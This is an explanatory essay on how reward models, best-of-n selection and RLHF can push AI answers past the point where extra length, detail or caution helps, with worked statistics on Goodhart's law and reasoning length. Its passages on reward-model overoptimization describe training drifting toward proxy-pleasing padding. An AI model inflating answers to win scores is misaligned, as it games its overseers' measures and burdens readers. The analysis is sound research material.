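# When more length, detail, politeness or caution stops improving an AI's answer and starts to harm it

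## Surface features, true quality and training on scores

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write an answer one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers shape how a model answers partly by scoring sample answers and training the model towards higher scores. Length, detail, politeness and caution can all influence those scores, and more of any of them can make an answer better or worse. The main point of a long answer may be hard to find, and a cautious answer may not help the user. Researchers want to know when more of each feature starts to harm an answer, and why training on scores can push a model beyond that level.

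### One question at three lengths

Suppose someone asks a chatbot at one in the morning how to sleep better. A 20-word answer might read, "Keep the same bedtime and wake time every day, skip coffee after lunch, and keep the bedroom dark and cool." This advice is sound, but it doesn't tell the reader which habit matters most or what to do right now.

An answer of 150 words has room for both. It can start with the fixed wake time, weekends included, and explain that morning light helps to set the body clock. It can also advise readers to get up and do something quiet until they are sleepy, and to see a doctor if the trouble lasts for weeks. For some readers, the advice to see a doctor matters more than all the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two answers to much the same question. One is plain and 24 words long, while the other is longer, uses headings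 and lists, and contains most of these extras.

The 900-word answer keeps everything from the 150-word version and adds the stages of sleep, melatonin, mattresses, tracking apps and a list of sixteen tips. It takes about four minutes to read, the advice to get out of bed is now tip eleven, and the sentence about the doctor looks like another routine disclaimer because three of them surround it.

The example is invented, but measurements show something like both losses. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) compared models' answers with and without a cue that the user prefers short ones. With the cue, the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite shrank from 478 words to 84. The model cut optional items more heavily, including 23% of them instead of 45%, but the share of decision-critical items it included also fell, from 88% to 70%. GPT-6 Luna's median answer shrank from 162 words to 108, and its share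 of critical items fell only from 97% to 94%.

The evidence that longer replies do harm is weaker. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), students showed the least understanding, and most often became confused again, after the longest quarter of an AI tutor's replies. The study did not deliberately vary length, and students with harder problems may have received longer replies. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding even after the analysis controlled for length, which at least suggests that extra content and extra words are different things.

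### What can be counted and what matters

A *surface feature* is a property of an answer that someone can see or count without judging whether the answer is right, such as its word count. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, computed twelve features from the text of each answer alone, including length, lists and headings, phrases of praise, caveats and refusals. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) even counts the words in capitals. *BiasReducer* (2026) treats length, formatting, emoji and hedging as attributes that can affect a score independently of the answer's quality.

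*True quality* is how well an answer serves the person who asked, whatever score it receives. People can easily confuse it with surface features because the same word can name both. For example, "caution" can mean the number of warning phrases or how safe the advice is to follow. In Chen and colleagues' data, the number of caution phrases had almost no relation to how safe people thought an answer was. But people did judge longer answers to be somewhat more factual and informative, whether or not they were.

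True quality depends on the question and on the reader. A medical student revising for an exam might welcome the 900 words on sleep. Chen and colleagues found some of this variation in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Among answers to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. This difference grew by 1.4 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and was smaller for people who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations.

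These ratings date from late 2023, when the median answer in the dataset had 57 words. In a rule-based search of the participants' written comments, 24% of participants asked for longer answers and 7% for shorter ones. Most of them were probably rating fairly short answers, so their preference for length is weak evidence about answers of several hundred words.

Nobody can measure true quality directly, so researchers use stand-ins, the simplest of which is correctness. Heo, Han, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *KMed-31B Technical Report*, trained a medical model on exam-style questions. They stripped each final answer down to letters and digits, compared it with a reference answer, and scored it 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This check is easy to run, and extra politeness cannot raise the score. But it only works where a reference answer exists, and the question about sleep has none.

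To grade answers to open questions, researchers rely on experts. For HealthBench, physicians wrote criteria for each of 5,000 health conversations. A grading model marks each criterion as met or unmet. The score is the sum of the weights of the met criteria, some of which are negative, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. This is much closer to what a patient needs than a multiple-choice key, but it has a flaw, because longer answers tend to meet more criteria.

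Heo and colleagues ran into the leak when they trained on such lists of criteria, known as rubrics. They rewarded one version of their model criterion by criterion and the other by a judge's single overall rating. After 200 training steps, the first version scored higher on the hard portion of HealthBench, 56.2 to 50.5, but its answers had grown to about twice the length of the other's. After an adjustment for length, the first version scored only 3.8 and the second 31.9. Neither the raw nor the adjusted scores measure true quality, and the size of the adjustment is itself a judgement about how much an extra paragraph burdens a reader.

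A third stand-in is a stronger "gold" judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large scoring model instead. They trained smaller models to imitate it, then checked how the large model scored the answers that the smaller ones chose. This set-up can produce as many "true" scores as needed but, as they acknowledge, it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually intend.

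People's preferences can also be a poor measure of an answer's quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined clinical answers and found that those preferred in head-to-head comparisons were systematically longer and tended to score lower on the safety-critical parts of a rubric.

A stand-in becomes a *proxy* when a developer uses it to select answers or train a model. The same rubric can be a yardstick in one project and a proxy in another. The difference matters because using a rubric as a proxy changes what the model does, instead of only measuring it.

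### From comparisons to a reward model

People find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score answers consistently. So developers have a model write two answers to the same prompt and ask a person to choose between them. They use many thousands of these choices to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how well people will like the answer. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a score instead of a next word.

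The link between scores and choices is a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If the 150-word answer about sleep scores 2 and the 20-word answer scores 1, the formula predicts that 73% of people will choose the longer one. With a gap of 3 the figure is 95%, and with no gap it is 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. A reward model's score therefore has meaning only in comparison with other scores for the same prompt.

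Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked the 150-word answer and 1.31 if they picked the short one. In the second case, the adjustment pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

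Preference data record which answer people chose, but not why. If people kept choosing longer answers because those answers mentioned the doctor, a score that simply rises with word count will fit many of the same choices. *SteerRM* (2026) lists length, politeness and formatting among the superficial attributes that sway reward models in this way. Reward models also don't always match human choices very closely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on human comparisons of long answers to web questions, and it agreed with the human choice 61.5% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Newer reward models may do better, but their scores still only predict what people prefer.

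### Using the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n*, which does not change the language model. The language model writes *n* answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. With *n* = 1, the reward model has no effect. Raising *n* selects more strongly for the proxy score, and Gao and colleagues tested values up to 60,000.

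Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. An update then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The process repeats with the updated model and a new batch. This is the last step of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which Lambert divides into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model.

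Best-of-n can only pick from what the original model writes in *n* attempts, whereas reinforcement learning builds each change on the one before, so it can lead to answers that the original model would almost never have produced. To limit this, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model. Singhal and colleagues maximized the reward minus 0.04 times a measure of that distance, and the average answer to their web questions still grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230.

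RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training process. The score can also come from something other than a Bradley-Terry reward model. For open medical questions, Heo and colleagues had another language model rate each answer against a rubric. They compared each rating with the average for the other answers to the same prompt, and trained the model towards the answers that scored above that average. This method uses the same cycle of writing, scoring and updating, and still depends on a proxy.

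### How far a model has moved

The usual measure of distance from the starting point is *KL divergence* (Kullback-Leibler divergence). It compares the optimized model with the model's *natural responses*, the answers it gives before any optimization against the proxy. For each answer from the optimized model, we divide its probability now by its original probability and take the logarithm. KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers the optimized model gives. It is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the *nat* if the logarithms are natural.

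Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use an example small enough to work by hand. A model has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half. Call them a short answer and a long one, and let the proxy score the long one higher. Under best-of-2 the short answer survives only if both draws are short, which happens a quarter of the time. The long answer has become 1.5 times as probable as before, and the short one half as probable. The KL divergence is

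0.75 × ln(1.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.5) ≈ 0.13 nats.

Best-of-4 brings it to 0.46. It never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, however large *n* becomes, because that is the value for a model that always gives the long answer.

Gao and colleagues, like many other researchers, calculate the figure for best-of-n with a shortcut formula, ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. In the two-answer example, the formula gives 0.19 and 0.64 instead of 0.13 and 0.46, and its result keeps growing without limit as *n* increases. Beirami and colleagues proved that it gives an upper bound, not the exact value. It is close to the exact value when each possible answer is so improbable that the *n* draws rarely include the same one twice, which is roughly true of most answers longer than a sentence or two. By this formula, best-of-1,000 corresponds to about 6 nats and best-of-60,000 to only about 10.

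KL divergence measures how far a model has moved, but not whether it has improved. It is also a poor basis for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in score.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a general warning about proxies: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish several ways this can happen, in a taxonomy that Gao and colleagues apply to reward models. Three are relevant to features such as length and politeness. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting on the proxy also selects for its errors. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization moves answers into a range where the old relation between proxy and quality no longer holds. In *causal* Goodhart, a feature accompanies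 quality without producing it.

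## What it means for quality to rise and then fall

Researchers who report that longer answers are worse could mean three things. They may have collected ordinary answers and found that the long ones scored lower. They may have lengthened some answers without changing anything else and found that quality dropped. Or they may have trained a model on a proxy that rewards length and found that its answers got worse. Each method produces a curve, and the three curves can have different shapes for the same model.

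### Three curves

A *feature curve* plots true quality against the amount of one surface feature, such as length. The height of the *natural* feature curve at 300 words is the average quality of the answers that the model happened to write at that length. The height of the *controlled* feature curve at 300 words is the average quality that a fixed set of answers would have if someone set every one of them to 300 words and changed nothing else. An *optimization curve* plots true quality against how hard a developer has optimized the proxy, measured, for example, in nats of KL divergence.

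If W is the amount of the feature, Q is quality, and Q(w) is the quality an answer would have with the amount set to w, then

natural curve at w = E[Q | W = w], controlled curve at w = E[Q(w)],

where E means the average. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, draw this distinction for reward-model scores. Suppose the negative texts in a dataset also have more typos. A reward model that ignores sentiment but dislikes typos will then give positive texts higher scores on average, and a careless analyst will conclude that it rewards positive sentiment.

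The natural and controlled curves are sure to match only if the amount of the feature is unrelated to everything else that affects quality. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), for example, two versions of an AI judge scored the same texts, and length was one of the strongest correlates of the gap between their scores. An AI editor then cut the 24 texts with the most unusual gaps to a median of 69% of their length, while instructed to keep every technical claim and number. The size of the gap changed by only 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to 0.21). This experiment measured disagreement between judges, not quality, and 24 texts is a small sample, but it shows that a strong association in natural text can vanish when someone edits the feature directly.

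It is hard to draw a curve for the effect of length alone, because added words also add explanation, repetition or padding. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five AI judges on two kinds of length difference. In one set of pairs, an expanded answer was about 2.8 times as long as the original and was meant to deserve a tie. On a scale from −1 (always prefers the shorter) to 1 (always prefers the longer), Llama 3.3-70B scored 0.44 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. In the other set, the shorter answer was a complete answer cut off partway, and every judge chose the complete version in at least 88% of pairs. Padding and missing content therefore have separate curves, as presumably do many other kinds of length change.

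Models that rewrite answers also make changes that nobody asked for. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. They therefore rewrite each answer twice, first to flip the attribute being studied and then to flip it back, and compare the two rewrites. Both have corrected typos, so the corrections don't affect the comparison. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions, which seems doubtful for length, because a model that cuts an answer in half loses details that it may not restore when asked to lengthen it again.

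The optimization curve differs even more from the other two. Training doesn't simply change the word count as an editor would, so we can't use the controlled curve to predict quality from the new average length. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems with a reward for correct answers minus a penalty for the length of the reasoning, which is the working that a model writes before its final answer. With Qwen3-4B, reasoning got shorter at first and then longer again, mainly because the wrong responses grew. When they rewarded length instead, the reasoning got longer, but in the later stages it also became more repetitive.

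A developer therefore can't use a natural curve that keeps rising up to 900 words to predict what will happen when training pushes answers to that length, because training may add a different kind of word. A falling optimization curve doesn't show which feature lowered quality, because the model may have become repetitive or flattering at the same time. The optimization curve may also never fall, even if the controlled curve has a peak, because training can stop before the model reaches it.

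### Falls, plateaus and diminishing returns

Suppose people rate answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words on a ten-point scale. Average ratings of 5, 7, 8 and 8.5 would show diminishing returns, because each extra hundred words raises the rating by less than the previous hundred did. Ratings of 5, 7, 8 and 8 would show a plateau, and ratings such as 5, 7, 8 and 6 would show a fall. In a fall, the slope changes from positive to negative, while under diminishing returns it only has to shrink.

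The shape of the curve can depend on which outcome is measured. If accuracy stays level as an answer grows from 300 words to 900, but the reader has to spend three times as long on it, a graph of accuracy would show a plateau even though true quality has probably fallen.

To look for a fall, researchers often fit a parabola, q = a + bw + cw², and check whether *c* is negative and statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a value so far from zero. But a negative *c* shows only that the fitted curve bends downwards, as it also does when returns diminish. The peak of the parabola, at −b/(2c), may lie beyond all the data.

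Even when a fitted parabola peaks within the range of the data, the true relationship may never fall. The statistician Andrew Gelman criticized this use of parabolas in *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025), and one of his readers gave an example in which *x* runs through the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and *y* is the logarithm of *x*, which never stops rising. The best-fitting parabola has a highly significant squared term and peaks at about 82.5. From there to 100, the parabola falls by 0.14, while the logarithm rises by 0.19. The parabola also fits well by the usual measure, with an R² of 0.93.

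A parabola can't level off, so one fitted to data that rise steeply and then flatten must eventually turn down, even if the data don't. The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn gives a recent example in *Bending Over Backwards* (2025). A psychology paper had fitted a parabola to data from 188 pairs of workers and supervisors and reported that workers are most creative when they use AI moderately. But 38% of the workers were near the bottom of the seven-point scale for AI use, and fewer than 10% were near the top. When Simonsohn removed the workers at the bottom, the downturn at the top disappeared, although the data at the top hadn't changed. A false downturn is a particular danger in research on length, where very long answers are often the rarest.

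### The two-lines test

In *Two Lines* (2018), Simonsohn proposed testing for the change of direction itself. To test for a rise and fall, his software package, *twolines*, first fits a smooth curve to the data and finds its highest point away from the edges. It then sets a breakpoint by shifting that point to strengthen whichever side has the weaker evidence. Finally, it fits one straight line below the breakpoint and another above it, without forcing them to meet. The data support a rise and fall only if the lower line slopes up, the upper line slopes down, and each slope is significant on its own.

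*Two-lines* (2017), an earlier post by Simonsohn, explains that a fitted line estimates the average slope over its range whether or not the true curve is straight. It therefore matters little here that straight lines are the wrong shape for most data. The post also describes a flaw that a reader found. When one range was noisier than the other, the test reported a false U shape about 20% of the time, and Simonsohn fixed this with standard errors that allow for unequal noise.

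The creativity result fails the test (p = 0.81). In *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges* (2014), Leif Nelson and Simonsohn apply an early version of the test to the claim that sports teams can have too much talent. The claim passed for basketball, with a significant decline at high levels of talent (p = 0.026), but failed for soccer (p = 0.53), although a parabola had shown a peak in both sports.

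Passing the test doesn't prove that a decline is real. Nelson and Simonsohn also found a significant decline in the data that Gelman was criticizing, which relate competition between firms to innovation. When a reader pointed this out, Gelman still didn't believe in the decline because of other problems with the data. He also warns, in *How to model a non-monotonic relation?*, that finding a rise and fall is like finding an interaction between two causes, which by his rule of thumb takes 16 times the sample needed for a simple effect. A small study that fails to find a fall is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

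### When hard questions get long answers

The two-lines test checks the shape of a curve, not its cause. Kostyshak's *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships* (2017) points out that a third variable can create a U shape between two others. For AI answers, the difficulty of the question is an obvious candidate.

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and tends to write longer answers to the hard ones. The table shows the number of correct answers at each length.

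| Questions | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16 of 20 (80%) | 54 of 60 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard | 4 of 20 (20%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 60 of 80 (75%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |

On both easy and hard questions, accuracy rises from short to medium answers and then stays level from medium to long. Yet the pooled accuracy in the bottom row rises to 75% and then drops to 45%, because three quarters of the medium answers are to easy questions and three quarters of the long answers are to hard ones. With enough data in this pattern, the pooled figures would pass the two-lines test. They would fall even if long answers were better than medium ones. If long answers were 95% accurate on easy questions and 40% accurate on hard ones, their pooled accuracy would be only 54%, still below the 75% for medium answers.

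The standard remedy is to compare several answers to the same question. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 answers per question from each model. They subtracted the question's average length from each answer's length, did the same for correctness, and looked at how the two differences were related. Questions that a model always got right or always got wrong drop out, because they give no information about how length relates to correctness.

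Comparing answers to the same question can show a rise in accuracy that doesn't appear in pooled data. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models on two sets of maths problems, and in all four combinations wrong answers were longer on average than correct ones. But when the paper ranked ten answers to each question by length, the shortest was the most accurate in only one combination. In the other three, accuracy peaked at the second or fourth shortest answer and then declined. This curve still doesn't show that extra length causes errors, because the lengths varied naturally and a model that has already made a mistake may write more while it tries to recover.

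Pooling different questions can also hide a real peak. Suppose answers of 20, 150 and 900 words score 9, 5 and 4 on a question asking for a country's capital, 5, 8 and 5 on the question about sleep, and 4, 5 and 9 on a medical student's revision question. The average is 6 at every length. A developer who saw only the averages might conclude that length makes no difference, even though the wrong length lowers the score by up to five points on some questions. Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this with Claude 3.7 on science questions. Length was not significantly related to accuracy overall, but it was on the hard graduate-level questions.

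He and colleagues tried to line up the peaks before averaging. For each question, they measured how far each response was from the average length of the *correct* responses, in standard deviations. They found a peak only for questions the model got right between about 25% and 75% of the time. Their method makes different questions comparable, but it may also create part of the peak. If a question has only two correct responses, both must lie within one standard deviation of their own average, so any response further out must be wrong, even if length has no effect. This distortion shrinks as the number of correct responses grows.

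### Reversing which answer is longer

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a controlled test, with lawyers as the judges. Claude Opus 4.6 did 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", set by prompts that asked for more or less depth, precision and so on. Lawyers who compared two versions chose the higher-level one 66.9% of the time. But that version was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so the lawyers may simply have preferred longer answers.

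The researchers kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker answer it was paired with, making it longer than the excellent one by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the rewritten one would have about 1,300. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 of these new comparisons. They chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the lengths were reversed, a drop of 26.7 percentage points (95% interval 11 to 41).

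Yang and colleagues use a simple model to split this advantage into two parts. Let L be the part, in percentage points, that goes with being longer, and let Q be the part from everything else. The excellent answer should then win 50 + Q + L percent of the time before the reversal and 50 + Q − L percent after it. This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about 66% of the original advantage went with length. The uncertainty is large, with their interval running from 44% to 94%.

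The researchers do not conclude that two thirds of the lawyers' preference was a bias towards length. A longer legal memo may contain more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer it. The new answers may also differ from the old ones in ways other than length, because the model wrote them afresh and the researchers kept only drafts that hit the word target. Also rewriting the weaker answers at their original length would help to separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of added length, but it would not show whether the lawyers preferred the extra words or the extra analysis.

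The experiment also can't show where quality peaks, because it compares only two lengths for each rival answer. But in the original comparisons, the size of the length gap made no clear difference. The lawyers chose the higher-level answer between 64% and 71% of the time whether the gap was under 340 words or over 960, which suggests they noticed which answer was longer but not by how much.

### Is "too much" harmful by definition?

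The claim that too much caution makes an answer worse is true by definition if "too much" means more than is good. Some research designs have this problem. If graders label a warning "excessive" only when they think it spoils the answer, the finding that bad answers contain excessive warnings is circular. The claim becomes testable when one person counts the warnings and another rates the answer without seeing the count. A fifth warning might then prove harmful, or it might make no difference because readers skip it.

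Loaded words don't always make a claim circular. Su and colleagues use "overthinking" for longer responses when a shorter one was already correct. The longer response may be correct too, so their definition leaves open whether overthinking lowers accuracy.

Counting words or warnings independently answers the objection, but it leaves a weaker version, which is that everything has a peak eventually. Nobody wants a million-word answer about sleep. Gelman suggests modelling a rise and fall as the sum of two processes, a benefit that levels off and a separate cost that grows. In a simplified version, with a constant cost *k* for each word,

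quality = 10 × (1 − e^(−w/100)) − k × w.

If each word subtracts a hundredth of a point for the reader's effort, quality peaks at 6.7 with about 230 words and falls to 1.0 by 900. If each word subtracts a thousandth of a point, quality peaks at 9.4 with about 460 words and is still 9.1 at 900. Both curves rise and then fall, but 900-word answers are a serious problem in the first case and hardly a problem in the second.

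## Length and detail

It is easiest to measure how much accuracy a model loses past the length at which accuracy peaks on maths and coding problems, because a program can check the final answer. A model's written reasoning can run to thousands of words, but users often don't read it, so extra length there does harm only if it takes more time and money or makes the answer worse. Extra length in the answer itself also gives somebody more to read.

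### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained many versions of three small models, varying how strongly the training discouraged long responses, and compared each version's accuracy with its average response length. One of their tests was AIME 2024, 30 problems from a US math competition for strong high-school students. The best length-controlled version of Qwen3-4B-Base got 24.7% of its responses right and averaged about 6,600 tokens per response. The version with no length penalty got 19.5% right and averaged over 12,000 tokens per response.

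Five points on 30 problems is a small difference, but the same pattern turned up elsewhere. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did best at an intermediate length on all four sets of maths problems and on two sets of coding problems. On the maths problems, this held for three ways of discouraging length. Qwen3-1.7B is a partial exception, because most of its curves had a mild peak among the length-controlled versions, but the version with no penalty matched or slightly beat that peak.

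Nohara and colleagues drew many responses to each problem and recorded the most common answer. As responses grew longer, the most common answer was correct on more problems, even where the share of correct responses had levelled off or fallen. These data suggest that long reasoning does not simply lead a model to the wrong answer.

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 9 correct, 1 wrong | 6 correct, 4 different wrong answers |
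| Problem B | 3 correct, 5 with the same wrong answer, 2 other wrong answers | 4 correct, 6 different wrong answers |
| Correct responses | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Problems where the most common answer is correct | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

With longer reasoning, the most common answer to problem B becomes correct, but more responses differ from it. The average share that differ, which Nohara and colleagues call mode leakage, rises from 30% to 50% in this example. In their data, mode leakage rose steadily with length for Qwen3-4B-Base. For the other two models, it was lowest near the length with the best accuracy and higher at shorter and longer lengths. Very short responses varied because no answer was dominant yet. Very long ones also varied, but their most common answer was correct more often than before.

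The best length therefore depends on how a developer uses the model. In the example, short reasoning is better for someone who receives a single response, while long reasoning is better for a developer who can draw ten responses and take the most common answer.

Each point on Nohara and colleagues' curves represents a separately trained model, and training may have changed more than length. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking responses to the same question by length, and found that accuracy peaked among the four shortest. For more than 60% of questions, the shortest response was correct, so longer reasoning could not have improved accuracy.

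Part of the decline at greater lengths may come from a cut-off. Su and colleagues stopped every response at about 8,000 tokens, and wrong responses on MATH, a set of competition problems, averaged more than 6,000, so some probably reached the limit before giving an answer. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) left out responses whose reasoning was unfinished at the limit and still found large differences. On maths problems, the response with the shortest reasoning beat a randomly chosen response to the same question by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points. Across all the benchmarks, the response with the longest reasoning did worse than a random one by 5.4 to 18.8 points. But lengths varied naturally in both studies, so mistakes may have made the responses longer, rather than length causing the mistakes.

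### More steps, more places to slip

In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) controlled the length of models' reasoning. They trained small models to add lists of numbers, with a signal that set how many additions to do in each step. For example, a model can work out 1+2+3+4+5+6+7 in six steps of one addition each or two steps of three. On sums with 24 additions, one model was right 96% of the time with 5 steps, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Over a wider range of lengths, accuracy first rose and then fell.

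Their explanation is that splitting a problem up makes each step easier but gives the model more places to slip. In the simplest version of their theory, a problem has T additions and the reasoning has N steps. At each step, the model may write down the wrong sub-problem, perhaps by dropping a number, with probability T/C. It may also get the sub-problem wrong, with probability T/(NM). C is the size of the hardest problem that the model has learned to handle, and M is the most additions that it can do in one step, so a stronger model has a larger M. The final answer is right only if every step is right, which gives

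accuracy = α × [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(NM))]^N,

where α is a constant. Adding steps makes each sub-problem easier, but the risk of writing it down wrongly stays the same at every step. Wu and colleagues show that accuracy is highest when the number of steps is

N* = TZ / (M(Z + 1)), where Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e).

W₋₁ is a branch of the Lambert W function, which recovers *w* from *w* × e^w. Z is always below −1 here, so N* is positive.

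If T is 20, M is 40, C is 2,000 and α is 1, then Z is about −1.15 and the best length is about 3.9 steps.

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.5% | 55.1% | 56.3% | 54.1% | 49.3% |

Accuracy is about as low with twenty steps as with one, but any number from two to ten comes within about two percentage points of the best. In this theory, accuracy falls with too many steps only because the model may write down the wrong sub-problem at each one. Without that risk (T/C = 0), accuracy would keep rising with more steps, towards about 61%. The theory therefore predicts a peak only where every extra step adds some risk that doesn't shrink as the steps get smaller.

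It also assumes that every step carries the same risk. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that the risk grows with each step, because a model retrieves the current state of a problem less reliably as the record of its own working gets longer. With their figures for GPT-4o, the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. This increase alone would cut the chance of an error-free run by about 5% over 10 steps and 37% over 30.

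Guo and colleagues' main test uses puzzles in which the model has to rearrange items into a target order. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. This drop can't be attributed to length alone, because the longer puzzles are also harder. Training a model on solutions of the best length raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, which suggests that badly chosen length was not the main obstacle. They limit their theory to tasks where a single wrong state ruins the result, and make no prediction about open-ended writing.

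Accumulated mistakes could also cause the spread in final answers that Nohara and colleagues measured. Random mistakes at different points in a calculation usually lead to different wrong answers, so the right answer can stay the most common one even when most responses are wrong. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since Nohara and colleagues didn't measure the mistakes themselves.

### Harder questions and stronger models

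In Wu and colleagues' formula, the best number of steps rises with the problem's difficulty and falls with the model's ability. If the sum in the example had 40 additions instead of 20, the best number would rise from 3.9 to 5.7, and each step would cover about seven additions instead of five. If the sum still had 20 additions but the model could do twice as many in one step, the best number would fall to 1.9.

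Ordinary language models show the same two trends. Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models write 60 solutions, as varied in length as possible, to each of 30 hard competition problems. The best length was 14 steps for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers) and 4 steps for the largest (72 billion). They also tested the smallest model on 100 problems, and the best length tended to be longer for problems it solved less often (r = 0.57). *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) reports both trends for the length that a model's reasoning settles at during training.

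For the 72-billion-parameter model, accuracy was as much as 40 points higher at the best length than at the longest. This probably overstates the gap, because sixty solutions spread over many lengths leave only a few at each. With so few, choosing the best length after seeing the results tends to favor one that scored well partly by chance.

Difficulty can also mean several things. *Critical Thinking* (Lee, Rush and Vafa, 2025) separates the number of steps a task needs from the number of possible states a solver has to distinguish. In one example, the solver decides whether a string such as 00110 contains an even or odd number of ones. A longer string needs more steps, but the only possible states are still "even" and "odd". Asking for the remainder when the count is divided by three would add a state but no steps.

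Across eleven models, the best length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps but only 0.23 with the number of states, where it ranged from −0.88 for one model to 0.84 for another. A question may therefore be hard without needing longer reasoning. These lengths also varied naturally, but Lee and colleagues compared responses to problems with the same number of steps and states, which removes much of the difference in difficulty.

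The trend may also fail for the hardest problems. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) found no clear best length for the hardest AIME problems, although longer reasoning could still lower accuracy on them. Models also don't reliably write more as questions get harder. One of the two models Su and colleagues studied averaged 6,646 tokens on MATH questions that it sometimes solved and the other never did, but 5,846 on questions that neither ever solved. Su and colleagues think models reason too little about questions beyond their ability, but it isn't clear that more reasoning would have helped.

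Shortening a model's reasoning can also make its answers less accurate. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested many prompts that change how a model writes its reasoning, for example as bullet points, as numbers only or in Chinese. Almost all of them fell on a single curve, with shorter reasoning giving lower accuracy whatever the format. With no written reasoning, GPT-4o got 42% of a set of maths questions right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 48%. On an example question, nearly every prompt that produced more than a certain number of tokens led to the right answer, and the rest led to wrong ones. Accuracy seems to rise with length and then level off, but a study of shortened reasoning would show the same pattern if accuracy fell at greater lengths and few of its responses were that long.

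### What detail gives a reader, and what it costs

One mistake does less damage to a written answer than to a calculation. If one tip in a long answer about sleep is wrong, the others can still be right. But length also burdens readers in ways that a maths score doesn't measure.

Detail helps mainly because a model usually knows little about the person asking, and an answer that covers more situations is more likely to include theirs. Detail also makes an answer easier to check. If a chatbot tells a tenant that the landlord must return the deposit within a certain number of days, and names the law that sets the deadline, the tenant can look it up.

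Every added sentence takes time to read, even for readers it wasn't meant for. Added claims also make an error more likely. If each claim is 98% likely to be right and the errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has an 82% chance of containing no mistakes, compared with 45% for an answer with 40 claims. The claims in the longer answer are just as accurate on average, so the harm depends on whether the reader acts on a wrong one.

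A long answer can also bury its main point. An added sentence may be true, relevant and quick to read, and still make the answer worse because a reader who skims misses the most important sentence. Someone who judges each detail separately will overlook this problem.

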